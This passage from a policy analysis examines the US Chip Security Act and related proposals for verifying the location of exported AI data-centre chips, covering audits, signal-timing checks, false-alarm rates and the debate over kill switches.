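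The market-loss argument is therefore convincing in the case of China, which would assume the risk is high and is already building its own chips. It is less convincing for a close ally in the next few years, because no European or Israeli company is close to replacing Nvidia in large AI data centres. However, if Nvidia loses customers' trust, rivals may catch up before it regains that trust.

Supporters of on-chip controls reply that these controls could allow more exports, because a government that can disable a diverted chip has less reason to ban the original sale. Yuyuantiantan presented CNAS's version of this idea as a bribe for installing backdoors. CSIS, despite its criticism, also wants the US to give foreign buyers easier access to chips if they accept voluntary verification.

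Whether a buyer gains by accepting a chip with a licence check depends on what else it could buy. A company in a country under strict limits may prefer such a chip to none, but a German company that can already buy the same chip without the check would be worse off. In China, the companies and the government may want different things, since the internet companies took the H200s they could get while 600,000 more waited for Beijing's approval. Beijing has turned away chips with no known shutdown mechanism, so it is unlikely to accept chips that have one, even if it is offered more of them.

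The buyer would also have to trust the US to keep to the deal. The US might promise to refuse licences only for stolen or smuggled chips, then add new conditions once the buyer had built a data centre around the chips it bought. A contract would help, but a foreign company might struggle to enforce it against a government that cited national security. The buyer could ask for longer licences or for other governments to share the decision to refuse one, but either would make a shutdown slower or less certain.

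Location verification could provide part of the benefit without giving anyone the power to stop a buyer's chips. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that US export officials have "no idea" which chips to investigate once they have gone overseas. Knowing each chip's rough location would let officials separate those that are very likely still in the right country from those that deserve a closer look. That could give them enough confidence to approve more sales, and buyers would only have to reveal where their chips are.

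## The US Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making location checks of this kind compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect the diversion of exported data-centre AI chips to countries or users that US export rules forbid. Foster's first plan combined the power to locate chips with the power to disable them. The Act adopts the power to locate them, and its later drafts state that it does not direct the government to require a kill switch.

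As of 9 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. It was part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence policy bill, which still needed votes in the House and Senate and the president's signature.

### From a tracking bill to the defence bill

According to Reuters, the bill of 15 May 2025 required chipmakers to build location technology into their chips before exporting them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July, includes both old and new wording, which shows some of the changes. It gives the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs US export controls, a year instead of 180 days to impose the first requirement. It also narrows the purpose of later upgrades from preventing, hindering and detecting unauthorised use to detecting diversion.

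The July draft's list of methods to study included ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have covered remote shutdown. The June 2026 version omits this item, and the numbering in the July draft suggests that the drafters were already deleting it.

The July draft also contains a clause about kill switches. The draft came about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia, so the clause cannot have been a response to that dispute.

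The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Its main requirement, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), no longer mentions location. Exported chips would need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". A company might meet this requirement without any signal from the chip, for example by regularly counting its chips.

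On 28 June, Bill Huizenga, a congressman from Michigan, filed another version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" with a different limit. The requirement would apply as far as it is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department would make after a study, which would give the department considerably more room to require little.

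By mid-July, the Senate was also preparing to put the Act into its defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released the final text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

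Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions amid Nvidia probe* (2026) describes the final bill as taking language from the Chip Security Act. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that exported data-centre AI chips would need a security mechanism to verify whether they have been diverted, and that this could apply to chips that South Korean companies buy. The report does not mention the kill-switch clause. Negotiators can rewrite or drop such provisions at the last stage, so the June wording may not have survived.

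### Audits and company attestations

The June amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include checks done by people. Commerce could accept periodic audits or inventories, periodic attestations by a reliable company, location checks based on signal timing, or any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. It could also vary the rules by region and company. For example, the Malaysian cloud company might face location checks while a German one only had to submit an annual statement.

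In an audit, inspectors visit the data centre and count the chips. This works even if the owner keeps the chips off the internet for security reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the Act, presents this as an advantage of the bill's flexibility. But an audit only shows whether the chips were there on the day of the visit. If inspectors come every six months, a chip that disappears at a random time will have been gone for three months, on average, before anyone notices.

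Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, criticizes the word "periodic" because a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can have the chips in place for the visit and ship them out the same day. Nuclear inspectors avoid this with random or short-notice visits. The criticism seems right, and the smuggler in CNAS's example fooled inspectors in much the way Rehman describes. The word "periodic" allows Commerce to send inspectors unannounced but doesn't require it.

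An attestation in the Act is a company's statement that it can account for all its chips, not the cryptographic report that a chip signs. The company would have to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including when they are sent for repair or disposal. The July 2025 draft allowed only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries to make such statements. The June amendment lets Commerce accept other companies it considers reliable.

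This is cheap, and probably adequate for a large American cloud company that runs its own buildings abroad and would lose a lot by lying. It would be a poor way to check a company like Megaspeed, because a smuggler willing to set up a shell company will also be willing to lie on a form.

### Measuring distance with a signal

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes a check that finds roughly which country a chip is in. S&P Global's podcast episode with Foster, *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), describes the check as a cryptographic challenge. The June amendment adds a "trusted landmark server", a computer whose location is known.

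Suppose Commerce approves a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, and the Malaysian company's chips are in the same region. A check could work like this:

1. The landmark server sends a chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from a holder of that chip's key.
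4. The server works out the greatest distance that the signal could have travelled in that time.

Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond), and no signal travels faster. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. A chip that answers a signal from Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds is therefore within 1,500 km of the city. It cannot be on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, the island at China's southern end, which is about 1,900 km away. The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at only about two thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

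Delays can only make a chip seem farther away. If a congested network stretches the reply to 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 4,500 km, which includes Beijing, so the server can no longer rule out that the chip is in China. The same thing happens if the server is too far away. Virginia is roughly 15,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, and a circle with that radius around Virginia contains all of China. The scheme therefore needs trustworthy servers fairly near every important data centre.

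A smuggler cannot make a signal from Shenzhen arrive sooner than the distance allows, but could steal the chip's key and use it to answer from another device in Malaysia. It would be even easier not to answer. A missing response would attract attention, but it could also mean that the chip is broken, in storage or switched off for repairs.

Location checks also can't detect remote use. A Chinese company can rent the Malaysian server over the internet, and every check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. According to Busan Ilbo, the final defence bill addresses this separately by requiring companies from countries of concern to get a US licence for remote use of advanced chips abroad above a certain scale.

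Tom's Hardware also reports a claim by two sources that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips with a similar method. This suggests the method is practical when the owner is willing. It is weaker evidence that the method would work against smugglers, because Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to hide where the chips are.

### A million chips and a 99.9% accurate check

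Even a very accurate check produces many false alarms if most chips are lawful. Suppose exporters have sold a million chips, smugglers have diverted 1% of them, and a check gives the right answer 99.9% of the time for both groups:

| | Diverted chips | Lawful chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,990 | 990 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 |

About one in eleven flagged chips is lawful. If smugglers had diverted only 0.1% of the chips, the check would flag 999 diverted chips and 999 lawful ones, so half the alarms would be false.

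A flag causes the 990 lawful owners little trouble if it leads only to a report. The Malaysian company gets a query, finds a faulty network connection, repairs it and runs the check again. If necessary, it can show an inspector the chip. But if a failed check automatically stopped the chip, all 990 owners would lose the use of their chips at once and would have to prove their innocence before restarting them.

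If it worked, remote shutdown would also stop the 9,990 diverted chips, whereas a report would leave them running. After a report, US officials can trace the seller, prosecute people within their reach and refuse further exports, but they can't switch off servers in a Shenzhen data centre. Supporters of the Act accept that limitation because people can correct a mistaken report.

Repeated checks make false alarms much more common. If each lawful chip faces one check a day and the errors are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup>, or about 31%, which amounts to roughly 300,000 lawful chips. Requiring two failures in a row would greatly reduce false alarms, since the chance of two independent errors is one in a million. A diverted chip would still fail both checks 99.8% of the time.

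In practice, though, the errors would be correlated. A broken cable affects every chip in a building, so the 990 failures might all belong to one company, and checking again ten minutes later would produce the same 990. An automatic shutdown would then halt that company's entire business. The 99.9% figure is also too high for diverted chips, because their holders are trying to defeat the check, and one who succeeds with a stolen key can pass it every time.

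### Reporting tampering

The July 2025 draft would have required licensed exporters to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been "subjected to tampering". The June 2026 amendment says only that Commerce's final rule "may include" a reporting requirement. But the trigger would be broader, with a report due whenever a mechanism, after reasonable time to check or repair it, failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country.

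Under the June amendment, tampering includes efforts to disable, spoof, falsify or get around a mechanism. If someone at the Malaysian company faked the location of 200 chips, the incident would be reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that enforces export controls. The chips would not erase their keys or stop working. This is close to Ansari's preference for evidence that inspectors can follow up.

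Smugglers won't report themselves, so the rule would rely on sellers, honest cloud companies and anyone else who noticed something odd. Commerce could check on them by verifying who owns a chip and where it is, keeping a register of exported chips with their locations and current users, and requiring companies in the supply chain to provide the information. Breaking the rules would violate US export-control law.

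That register would be very useful to investigators, but also to spies and saboteurs, because it would list the locations of much of the world's AI computing power outside the US. A thief who copied it would know which buildings to attack, though they could not use it to switch off the chips.

### The later study of stronger protection

The June amendment postpones any stronger tamper controls. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would assess whether the first mechanisms needed improvement. It would have to examine methods of preventing people from tampering with or disabling chips.

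For each method, Commerce would estimate its cost, its effect on the chip's performance, "the potential for the introduction of new vulnerabilities" and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. These are the right criteria for a sealed enclosure or a licence check. A temperature sensor that blows a chip's fuses might be expensive to defeat but create a serious new vulnerability, because a cooling failure could trigger it.

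Commerce could then require the improved mechanisms, but would not have to. The July 2025 draft said that the Secretary "shall" require any that the department found appropriate, whereas the June amendment says "may". If the June timetable survived and the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First report to Congress | 29 July 2027 |
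| Proposed rules | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of improvements | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement to use improvements from that study | About the end of 2030 |

Rehman objects that some of these periods are longer than the time left before very powerful AI arrives, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster, and Rehman wants people to press it to do so. The objection is strongest for location checks, because much of the technology already exists. The deadlines matter less for sealed enclosures, because the hardware would take years to develop anyway.

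### What the kill-switch clause excludes

Under the June amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area. The clause also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

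The clause is an important limit because it rules out the argument that a chip is only properly "secured" against diversion if it stops working in China, and that Commerce therefore has a duty to demand a shutdown switch. It also covers mechanisms that only slow a chip, since these hinder its capability too. RAND's fallback to 1% of normal performance would surely count, as would a usage licence that stopped the chip when it expired.

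The Act also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It covers only products for data centres.

But the clause does not ban kill switches. The June amendment provides only that nothing in it orders the Secretary to require one, so the Secretary may still be free to do so. A ban would read "the Secretary may not require a kill switch". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* therefore overstates the clause when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

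It is harder to say whether the law would give Commerce that freedom. The later study can cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", and the Secretary may then require the improvements it identifies. A licence check fits that description. Chipmakers would reply that Congress mentioned kill switches because it did not want them, and that the amendment tells Commerce to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks. A court might well agree, but an explicit prohibition would have avoided the dispute.

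The clause also would not stop Nvidia from voluntarily adding a shutdown feature, or another government from demanding one. It applies only to its own section of the defence bill, so it would not cancel the Commerce Department's powers under other export-control laws. Congress could also pass a different law next year. Buyers in China already distrust American chips and would probably pay more attention to these gaps than to the reassurance the clause offers.

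### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters of the Act argue that smuggling is common and that the bill lets Commerce choose among practical ways to detect it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once claimed there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he had abandoned that position by his Senate hearing, where he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work together. This concedes much of the case for government involvement, though it does not endorse the Act.

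The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes the association calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

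Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia representatives who were helping him with technical questions had told him privately that the company could do what the Act required. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

Foster is a cosponsor of the Act, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But Nvidia's behaviour fits his account. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud providers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, says the purpose is to prove where the GPUs are. Huang testified that Nvidia deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia would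 be unlikely to impose the tool and then advertise it to the Senate if it thought that tracking was infeasible.

The association has a better point about testing. Fleet Intelligence depends on the operator's cooperation and cannot check the integrity of Hopper GPUs, and nobody has shown publicly that location checks can withstand determined smugglers across a million chips. It is therefore fair to call the checks "untested" against a hostile holder. "Infeasible" is hard to defend, because the bill would accept an inspector's count.

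The June amendment also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. If location checks don't work, Commerce can choose something else. This largely answers the industry's objection, but it creates a problem for supporters, because a rule that requires only easy measures may miss competent smugglers. For example, annual statements from trusted companies would satisfy the wording but catch very few smugglers.

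Chipmakers also worry about losing customers, and the June amendment offers them two concessions. Commerce would have to report any ways to loosen export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms, and it could waive the Act's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. To grant a waiver, Commerce would also have to find that the requirements were inconsistent with national security and that its other export powers had not dealt with the spread of foreign chips outside the rules. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

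Looser rules are unlikely to extend to China. According to Busan Ilbo, the final defence bill would require the Commerce Department to deny all licences to export chips above a certain performance level to companies in countries of concern. The department could not change that level for 18 months, so those companies would be denied Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips for at least that long. A stricter ban makes smuggled chips more valuable, so the United States will depend more on detecting diversion afterwards as the ban becomes more effective at the border.

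### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip could not connect until the licence was verified. The proposal revives the start-up lock he proposed in May 2025 and would bring shutdown back into the debate after the Act had mostly removed it.

The effect of the licence requirement would depend on what the chip needed a licence to do. If it needed one only to join the internet, a smuggler could still train a model on chips kept offline. If it needed one to exchange data with other chips, a smuggler could use each chip alone but would struggle to train a large model. If it needed one to start, the bill would create a deadman's switch much like those in Petrie's designs. Newsroom America's summary does not specify which of these Foster has in mind,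 who would issue the licences, or how long they would last.

The June amendment's kill-switch clause would not block his plan, because it governs only how the Chip Security Act is interpreted, and a later law could require what that Act does not. The Act might make his plan easier to carry out. An authoriser would need to know which chips exist, who owns them and whether they are where they should be, and Commerce's register and location checks would provide most of this information. Opponents of remote shutdown therefore have some reason to be wary of the Act even if it contains no shutdown power.

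If the authoriser refused an operating licence after any failed location check, the 990 lawful chips in the example would stop working because of a faulty connection. Foster's bill could avoid this by treating a failed check as a reason to investigate and letting the owner renew its licences until an official had reviewed the evidence. The delay would give smugglers some extra weeks of computing, and Congress would have to decide how many weeks to allow.
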